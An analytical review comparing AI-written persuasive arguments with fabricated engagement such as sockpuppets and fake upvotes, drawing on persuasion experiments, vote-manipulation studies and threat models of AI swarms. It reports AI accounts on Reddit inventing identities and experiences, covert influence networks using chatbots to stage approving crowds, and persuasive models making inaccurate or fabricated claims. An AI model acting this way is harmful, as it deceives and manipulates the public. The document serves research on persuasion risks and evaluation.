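# Fabricated engagement or persuasive content: which is the main channel of AI influence?

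## What is being compared, and what the claim says

AI systems can influence what people believe in at least two ways. They can write messages that argue for a view, and they can run accounts that make a view look more popular than it is. The studies collected in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, are mostly about the messages. In these studies, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them AI-written text or let them talk with a chatbot, and then ask again. Some researchers now argue that making a view look popular influences people more than arguing for it. If they are right, a safety test designed like these studies would miss the larger part of the danger.

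Suppose someone writes on a town forum that the council should close the high street to cars. An AI-run account could reply with a good argument against the plan, citing traffic counts and the experience of a similar town. Alternatively, it could post a weak reply ("this will kill the shops, end of"), and within an hour forty other accounts run by the same AI system could upvote it or write "exactly" and "finally someone said it" underneath. The first approach gives readers a reason to oppose the plan, while the second makes it look as though forty of their neighbours oppose it.

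Both stories have real counterparts. For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", the symbol a poster gives a comment that changed their view. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorized in a statement that appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

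OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a crowd of approving accounts run by a covert network of Chinese origin. The operators had ChatGPT write a comment for one "main" account and then a string of replies for other accounts to post beneath it. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a campaign connected to a marketing company in the Philippines, in which dozens of TikTok accounts posted comments under videos from five channels that the campaign ran. The comments were about ten words or fewer and typically praised President Marcos.

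### The two channels

Persuasive content is text, speech or dialogue meant to change a belief through the reasons, facts or stories it contains. Fabricated engagement is votes, likes, shares, follows or replies from accounts that only appear to represent independent people. Engagement, real or fake, is a social signal, which is any visible sign of what other people think of a message.

Fabricated engagement takes several forms that give a reader different information. A vote or a like adds one to a count without any words. An affirmation is a reply or an award that approves of what someone has said without adding an argument, like the "exactly" in the forum thread. A speaker's follower count lends weight to everything they post. When many accounts repeat one view in their own words, they create apparent consensus, the impression that most people in a group hold that view. These accounts are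 often sockpuppets, false identities whose operator hides the connection between them.

Sellers of fake engagement divide up their products in much the same way. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments for 126 test posts and traced the deliveries to 30,011 fake accounts. American law also has a definition, in a Federal Trade Commission rule (Federal Register, 2024). It covers any public measure of influence that comes from bots, hijacked accounts or invented individuals, or that otherwise fails to reflect what a real person or organisation did or thought. The ban applies only to misrepresentation for a commercial purpose, so buying likes for a political cause appears to fall outside it.

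Comments are hard to classify because a single comment can belong to both channels. A sockpuppet that writes "I run a shop there, and we lost a third of our trade when they tried this in June" gives a reason and also makes the crowd look one person larger. An experimenter who shows people ten such comments and finds that opinion moved cannot tell whether the reasons or the number of commenters moved it. To find out, the experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed, either by showing the same argument with different numbers of supporters or by showing the same number of supporters with and without an argument. The Zurich accounts raise a smaller version of the problem, since their identities were false even where the comment stood alone. It seems fair to count a lone argument from a false identity as persuasive content, because no crowd is involved.

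### Why other people's agreement moves anyone

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that their colleagues used "group influence" to mean two different things. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, whether to win their approval or to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, and a person under normative pressure may say things they do not believe.

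Informational influence can be reasonable. An undecided reader of the high street thread might think that any independent neighbour is right about such matters 60 percent of the time. One approving neighbour should then move that reader from even odds to 1.5 to 1 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Forty approving neighbours, each judging separately and with nobody dissenting, should multiply the odds by 1.5 forty times, to about eleven million to one. Nobody reasons that far, but fake upvotes exploit the same inference. They mislead the reader about how many separate judgments stand behind the comment, even though they make no false statement about the high street. If an operator would have cast all forty votes whatever the truth, the votes are not evidence.

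To separate the two influences, Deutsch and Gerard ran Solomon Asch's line-matching task on 101 students. In Asch's version, actors give plainly wrong answers before the real participant replies. Some of the students sat face to face with three actors and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow participants. The false majority was wrong on 24 of the 36 trials, and students went along with it an average of 7.08 times face to face and 5.92 times behind partitions. People who judged alone in Asch's own experiment averaged well under one error. Most of the effect therefore remained when nobody could see who had answered, as one would expect if the students were treating the others' answers as evidence.

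The split is only approximate. Each setting had just 13 students, and some of those behind partitions did not realise that they were anonymous, so part of the 5.92 may still be normative. In another condition, the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Errors rose to 12.47, and about half of those students mentioned, unprompted, feeling obliged to the others. Anonymity therefore does not remove normative pressure from people who feel that they belong to the group, which matters for online communities where everyone uses a pseudonym. Prior commitment reduced errors. Students behind partitions who first noted their own answer on a wipe-clean pad that nobody else would see made 3.90 errors instead of 5.92.

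The distinction matters because the two influences tend to change different things. According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Simply Psychology's *Understanding Conformity* links normative influence to compliance, a change in public behaviour. Private belief here means what a person reports believing when nobody in the group can see the answer. Public behaviour is what they say, like or share in front of others, and it can change without a change in private belief.

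Some recent experiments on AI are designed to separate compliance from conversion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one real participant joined a video call with six actors, answered aloud, and then filled in an individual form. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people discussed questions with three AI agents. Researchers asked them separately about compliance and conversion, but relied on the participants' own sense of which had happened. Many other measures don't clearly separate the two. A delta on r/ChangeMyView, for instance, is public, and a poster may award one partly out of courtesy.

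Whether to measure changes in private belief or in public behavior depends on the harm. Voters mark their ballots in secret, so an operation meant to swing an election by persuasion has to change what they privately believe. An operation meant to silence critics can succeed without changing anyone's mind. The two effects also reinforce each other, because a person who goes along in public adds a genuine like to the fake ones, and the next reader sees the total.

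### Three claims under one name

The boldest statement of the case for fabricated engagement comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a *Science* article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026). AI swarms are groups of many AI-run accounts that coordinate while appearing to be separate people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that such accounts can like one another's posts and create an illusion of majority agreement, and that "citizens then update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence." They cite no source for that sentence, and they describe the harms that follow from it as conditional. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, made a weaker claim for a general audience in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, writing that people update their views "partly based on social evidence". Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the claim in *Science*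 is a comparison, so supporting it requires data on the effects of both peer norms and evidence.

It also needs a unit, and here the claim divides into three that can be true or false separately.

The narrowest version of the question is whether, when a person sees a message once, forty upvotes on it would change their belief more than a better argument would. An experiment can answer this, at least for a given topic and audience.

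A wider version concerns a whole campaign, or each dollar spent on one. Here the result depends on reach, the number of real people who see a message or signal, as well as on the effect per person. To take invented numbers, if an argument moves each reader by 4 points on a 100-point scale and 1,000 people read it, the campaign has produced 4,000 points of movement. If fake votes move each reader by only 1 point but lift the post in front of 10,000 people, they have produced 10,000. The weaker signal wins on volume. (Adding points up like this treats one person moved by ten points as equal to ten people moved by one, which may be wrong for an election.)

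The same applies to costs, some of which outsiders can observe. The University of Cambridge publishes an index of what it costs to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found 156,000 fake views on X on sale for 10 euros. But a bought view can raise a post's view count without anyone seeing the post, so the purchase helps the buyer only if the higher count impresses real readers or leads the platform to show them the post.

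For persuasive content, too, the effect of a single exposure can differ from the effect of a campaign. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion barely changed people's political views. In a pilot on attitudes to social media, the researchers gave the AI a confidential instruction to argue one side only when the participant raised the subject. An AI that has to wait for the subject to come up may get few chances to persuade, which is one possible reason a strong effect in a single sitting might not build up over weeks.

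People who study influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes or does, sometimes base the campaign version of the claim on experience. Carl Miller, of the British think tank Demos, told the Columbia Journalism Review that operators set out to "agree with people's worldviews, flatter them, confirm them" and then to make use of that. He called the common picture of operators trying to change minds with convincing falsehoods naive. This is testimony about what operators do, and they could be wrong about what works or prefer flattery because it is easy.

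The third version concerns catastrophic risk, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the *Science* article, names synthetic consensus as the main danger. The article itself outlines an extreme case in which coordinated doubt about courts and electoral commissions makes emergency rule acceptable. That kind of disaster depends on mass opinion, which fake crowds might influence a great deal. Other disasters might depend on an AI system persuading one official or engineer to make a single bad decision, and fake likes would be of little use for that. Someone could therefore accept that social signals influence people more than arguments do, per exposure and per dollar, and still think that the worst outcomes depend on argument.

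### How experiments put a number on influence

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. The groups then differ on average only in what they were shown, so a later difference between them is due either to that or to luck. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,442 Reddit posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users to nine conditions. In eight of them, an account presented as either a person or a bot gave the user a small award, with a message that praised their logic, empathy or integrity, or told them that they had won a lottery. In the ninth, the researchers only observed.

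Oda and colleagues used that last group as a control, to estimate how much the award recipients would have written anyway. They concluded that the awards did not make people more active, and that lottery awards from a bot made them slightly less so. They measured behaviour in the twelve hours after the award, so the result doesn't show whether praise made anyone surer of their opinion.

When the outcome is a belief, studies usually measure the average change in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group, and report it as a shift in points. For example, in one of the studies in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each gave their stance on five political propositions, read a paragraph for each, and gave their stance again. Four of the paragraphs argued for a position and one was off-topic. If agreement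 rises by 5 points after the arguments and by 1 point after the off-topic text, the shift is 4 points.

Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this as a range. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the range each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true effect. For a difference between two groups of equal size, the range extends on each side of the estimate by roughly

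1.96 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation (how widely individual changes scatter around their average) and n is the number of people in each group.

Suppose s is 25 points and each group has 500 people, which makes the margin 3.1 points. If an argument shifts belief by 4 points and fake upvotes shift it by 2, their intervals run from 0.9 to 7.1 and from −1.1 to 5.1. The difference between the two shifts is 2 points, plus or minus 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show which has the larger effect, even though only the argument's interval excludes zero. With 5,000 people per group, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and the same 2-point difference would be clear. A comparison of two channels therefore needs large samples, and it needs both channels in the same experiment, because separate studies also differ in topic, audience and wording.

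The work therefore starts by measuring each channel alone, first arguments and then votes, likes and apparent agreement, to see whether it has an effect worth comparing. The next step is to examine experiments that compare the two directly, which bear on the claim about a single exposure. Accounting for reach, ranking and cost then turns an effect per reader into an effect per campaign, which can be checked against the record of real operations. These steps are needed before there is a basis for revising threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm) and persuasion evaluations (tests of how much a model's own messages persuade the people who read them).

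## Measuring what AI-written arguments do on their own

### How a persuasion experiment works

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate a statement, then read a text or chat with a model told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated or doesn't chat at all.

The control group matters because ratings change even when nobody argues. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who rated a conspiracy theory of their own choosing at 50 or higher. Some of them had probably given a higher rating than they would on another day, so the average was likely to fall when they were asked again. The control group talked with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, and their belief still fell by 1.4 points.

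Some studies don't use a neutral chat as the comparison. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) compared people who had talked to a model backing one candidate with people who had talked to a model backing the rival. The difference between the two groups combines the persuasive effects in both directions, so it tends to be larger than a difference measured against a neutral chat.

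Some researchers ask participants the same question again weeks or months later, which shows how much of the shift lasts. It also helps address the concern that participants may guess what the researchers hope for and adjust their immediate answers to please them. Someone who did that has little reason to stick to the adjusted answer five months later.

### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

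Agreement rose by 8.3 points relative to the control group when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when it was told to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the canvasser listens at length and trades personal stories.

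The researchers also varied the models and the format, with these results:

| What changed | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, probably the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
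| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| A conversation in place of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large amount of text. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that post-training can matter more than model size. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each draft reply would be, then used it to choose among drafts. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator without a leading laboratory's resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model. Personalization added little, which is surprising because much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns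 messages tailored to each voter.

The last row of the table matters most for a comparison with fake votes, because someone scrolling through a forum usually reads a comment without debating its author. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 6.1 points for a single message by GPT-4o and 6.9 for one by GPT-4.5, about two thirds of the effect the same models had in conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. For a forum comment, 6 or 7 points is therefore a better benchmark than the 10.6.

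Models that persuaded more were often less accurate. The researchers compared a sample of accuracy ratings from a model with web search against those of professional fact-checkers, then had the model check 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in conversations with those settings were inaccurate.

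A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Voters and conspiracy believers

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues) tested whether talking to an AI model could change people's choice between two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. That choice may be harder to change than an opinion on a policy someone has hardly thought about. In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the gaps ran from 6.3 to 9.8 points. These are stated intentions rather than votes, and the American analysis was exploratory. According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the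 effect persisted more than a month later.

Lin and colleagues also told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the share of people choosing the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points after an ordinary conversation with the model that backed him, but by only 2.5 after one without facts. The effect did not weaken significantly for his rival Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Yet Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who also worked on the voter study, describe a dramatic loss of persuasiveness in both countries. Different measures could explain the discrepancy, since someone can warm to a candidate without switching their vote.

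As in the British experiments, some of the models' claims were inaccurate. Models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

*Just the Facts* investigates why conversations with an AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought evidence could hardly weaken. The same three researchers had reported in 2024 that these conversations reduced belief substantially, and that the effect showed no substantive change after two months. In the new study, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model turned this into a single statement for them to rate, and then argued against it.

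In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, or by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

- When participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.
- When the instructions presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9.
- When the AI had instructions to inform rather than persuade, it fell by 11.6.
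- When the AI kept its replies as short as it could, it fell by 13.8.
- When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it fell by only 3.8.

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without evidence to use, the model relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. Its replies to believers in a 9/11 conspiracy, for instance, often included requests to think of the victims and first responders. In a second experiment with a newer model, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8.

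These results are good evidence that the content of a message can change beliefs, even confidently held ones. They are less informative about propaganda, because the AI usually argued for the side with better evidence.

### Tests of newer models

Two 2026 papers tested later models. Both found that AI persuades well, but they reached different conclusions about how. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI averaged 13.9 points in the experiments with online workers and debaters.

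The same team measured behaviour as well as opinion. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. For donations, they could detect neither effect after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points most of a year after one conversation is still notable, and it is hard to explain as politeness.

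In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States. They measured the percentage of people who supported a policy after the conversation, rather than points on a scale. Chatbots raised support for lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, and a human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots because a conversation takes longer than a video.

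They also used the exact instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which told the model to supply facts, and found no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The researchers suggest that the difference lies partly in the models. A model that already uses plenty of evidence may gain little from being told to use more, although that would not explain why GPT-5 got worse.

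### Good arguments or many claims?

A persuasion test measures something close to reasoning if people respond to the quality of an argument rather than the number of claims in it. If they respond to the number, a model can persuade them by making more claims, and the soundness of each one matters less.

The case for quantity rests mostly on work by Hackenburg and his colleagues. In their 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of shift. In 2026, they held the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it then did no better than debaters coached by the researchers. Across 13 groups in the 2026 experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive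 effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

On the other reading, an argument works because it addresses a person's own reasons, and further claims add little. The short replies in *Just the Facts* had half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer claims, with no sign of a weaker effect. A single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations, and found no relation between citing sources or numbers and how much people's views changed. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation, but a chatbot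 may do this mainly with people who are already changing their minds.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. In the 2026 experiments, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling added about the same amount. Slowing the AI down divided its claims by about 3.1 and cost it 4.2 points. The short replies in *Just the Facts* divided the claims by about 1.5. If the same relation held there, the loss should have been

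4.2 × ln(1.5) / ln(3.1) ≈ 1.5 points

Costello and colleagues calculated that their first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. A loss of 1.5 points would have been invisible, so their result doesn't count against quantity. (Conspiracy beliefs may of course respond differently from opinions on policy.)

None of these studies held the number of claims fixed while varying their quality, which is the experiment that would settle the question. The instruction to avoid facts removes evidence, sources and reasoning all at once, and the speed limit changes length, pace and content together. It seems likely that people need some relevant evidence before they change their views much, and that more of it usually helps. Accuracy itself appears to have little effect on persuasion. In the 2025 study, a Llama model told to fabricate information persuaded people no better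 than one told to use facts.

Even if the number of claims matters, it is unclear why. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that more claims give a listener more chances to hear a convincing one, but also that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. People who do that are judging by a count, much like readers who look at upvotes.

An argument's effect also depends on how people view its source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, although the effect was still large among those who trusted it little.

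### The covert test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the University of Zurich's accounts answered people on r/ChangeMyView who, unlike the participants in those experiments, did not know they were in a study. The episode therefore looks like the real-world test that the other work lacks.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the 34 accounts operated. For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies, a model judged them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others used models' guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

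The reported total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is about one for every thirteen comments. That rate is hard to interpret. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they are willing to hear the other side, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people. A delta counts a small concession the same as a complete change of mind, and there is no opposite award for a comment that hardened someone's original view. Nobody measured the posters' beliefs privately before and after, or asked them again a month later. The count itself is also uncertain, because Jaidka and Ahmed mention public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account, which can't be true of all 34 accounts if the total is 137.

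The number would mean more if Jaidka and Ahmed had been able to compare it with the rate for human comments in the same threads. They worked from an archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The archive doesn't show which model or method produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether personalization helped. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 75 percent appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research, and 65 percent to personal experience.

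That experience was invented. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, a demographic group or something it had lived through. One account claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain complex social issues better than most political analysts. Such a report from a real person would be weak evidence, but here the account gave readers false evidence along with its argument.

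Invented identities therefore blur the two channels, even in a single comment. A reader who believes the author is a trauma counsellor or an immigrant gets both an argument and the false impression that one more such person holds that view. To separate the effects, the Zurich team would have had to post the same arguments with and without the biographies, and none of their three methods did that. Their test shows that undisclosed AI accounts can earn deltas, but it provides little evidence of whether the reasons or the invented identities persuaded readers.

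### Paid attention and no crowd

The large effects come from experiments in which researchers paid people to attend to a single speaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows how much this can matter by comparing an ordinary persuasion experiment with everyday use of a chatbot. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

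The covert conversations had less effect partly because the subject rarely came up, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But even those who did see the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Passing remarks to people who are busy with something else are less persuasive as well as less frequent, so the figures from paid experiments can't simply be multiplied by the number of people who might see a message.

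Participants in all these experiments also saw the argument without a score, rival replies or any sign of what other people thought of it. On a forum, approving replies could make the same argument more persuasive, and downvotes could keep people from reading it.

The closest thing to a crowd in this research is the participants' friends and family. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether people close to them had said they agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, talking to the AI still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 in the whole sample. The effect looks weaker among people who reported more agreement, but the experiment found no clear evidence that the agreement made the difference.

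## Measuring what votes and likes do on their own

Researchers who study votes and likes keep the message the same and change the number of votes or likes shown beside it, whereas a persuasion experiment changes the message. Some then record which song people try or how they vote on a comment, others record clicks and shares, and a few ask people what they believe. The effects are clearest for small, quick choices and weakest for beliefs.

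### Which songs people try

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so if a song did much better in one world than in another, the likely reason was that visitors had followed one another.

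In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the groups differed only in whether they saw the counts. In the second, visitors who saw counts also saw the songs in order of popularity. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 when a single song gets nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's share in one world and its share in another.

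| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Inequality, ranked list | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, random grid | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Unpredictability, ranked list | 0.004 | 0.013 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1 percent, so in the ranked list a song's share differed between worlds by more than half of what an average song received. Much of this difference seems to come from the ranking, since inequality rose by 0.10 with the counts alone and by 0.31 with counts and ranking together. Quality still limited the results, since the songs people preferred when they saw no counts rarely did badly and the least preferred rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

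Those counts were true, but *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

It is less clear that the counts changed what anyone thought of the music. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, went back to the data from the first two experiments and split each visitor's decision into two steps, trying a song and then downloading it. In their model, the chance that someone tries a song is proportional to

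v × (αa + d)

where v is how often people click on that position on the screen, a is the appeal of the song's title, d is the number of downloads so far, and α sets how much titles matter relative to downloads. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a probability that depends only on the song itself.

The appeal values of all 48 songs add up to 1, so α works like a number of imaginary downloads, divided among the songs according to the appeal of their titles. The model fitted best with α at 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked list. Each world ended with about 1,000 real downloads, so by then the download counts had roughly as much weight as the titles in the grid and five times as much in the ranked list.

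This model came close to the inequality and unpredictability the original researchers observed, even though the count never affects whether a visitor downloads a song after listening to it. Krumme and colleagues conclude that other people's choices influenced what visitors tried, and affected what they downloaded only indirectly. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect. They show that songs with appealing titles were no more likely to be downloaded after a listen, but only for visitors who saw no counts, so this can't show whether a count changes anyone's judgement. The model's good fit is better evidence, though a different model might fit as well.

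If forums work the same way, forty fake upvotes would lead more people to read the comment about the high street shops but would do little to change how those people judge it.

A false lead can also fade. *The marginal majority effect* (2026) analyses an experiment with seven questions of taste, such as which of two pieces of art people liked more. In one version, 3,500 participants saw the earlier answers plus a fake head start of about 110 to 10 for the less attractive option. That option began with 92 percent of the displayed choices and would have had to win 92 percent of new participants to keep that share. The researchers estimated how many people chose each option at each level of displayed popularity. According to their theory, a false lead could not have become permanent on any of the seven questions, though a temporary lead would be enough for an operator who needs it only for a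 few hours.

### Votes on comments

Comments on news sites often take a position, and Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how a single fake vote affected comments on an unnamed site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one upvote or one downvote and left the rest alone. They added 4,049 fake upvotes and 1,942 fake downvotes, according to a news report reposted by Observatório da Imprensa. The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average.

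Fake downvotes had no comparable effect. They attracted more real downvotes, but even more upvotes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that comments given fake downvotes ended up with slightly higher scores than untouched comments, a difference that could have been due to chance.

According to the researchers, an early vote of either kind drew attention to a comment, and people on this site mostly voted up. Aral also told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative judgements and more likely to "correct" them. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary comment receives nine upvotes and one downvote, for a score of 8. If a fake downvote brings one more real downvote and one more corrective upvote, the score is still 8, not counting the fake vote. If a fake upvote instead brings two more real upvotes, nobody sees an unfair judgement to correct, and the score rises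 to 10, again not counting the fake vote.

Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiments, wondered whether this positive bias was peculiar to the site. A larger experiment on Reddit suggests it may have been. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. They recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own votes. A fake upvote raised a post's average score by 11 percent, and a fake downvote lowered it by 5 percent. For comments, the upvote had no reliable effect on the average score, while the downvote cut it by 37 percent.

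For comments, this is nearly the opposite of the earlier result. One difference is that Reddit ranks comments by score, while the earlier experiment did not. A comment that loses a vote on Reddit can drop in the ranking, so fewer people see it and have the chance to correct the vote. The averages also warrant some caution, because a few very popular items can dominate them, and Glenski and Weninger's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether fake upvotes helped comments.

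Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether a fake upvote attracted people who were already inclined to be positive, or made similar people vote more positively. They could do this because they observed the same users many times, and each user could vote up, vote down or abstain. Their 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias reports little evidence of the first effect and some evidence of the second, which they call opinion change. But this is a change in how people rated a comment, not necessarily in their views on the issue. Someone can upvote an attack on the council because it is funny, or because others seem to have enjoyed it, and still want the street closed to cars.

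The effect also varied by subject. Fake upvotes had a lasting influence on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. *Culling the herd* (2016), which describes an experiment with a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings are harder to manipulate when people can learn about quality from other sources. But fake upvotes did work on political comments, so other sources may not protect votes on well-known political questions.

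### Clicks, likes and shares

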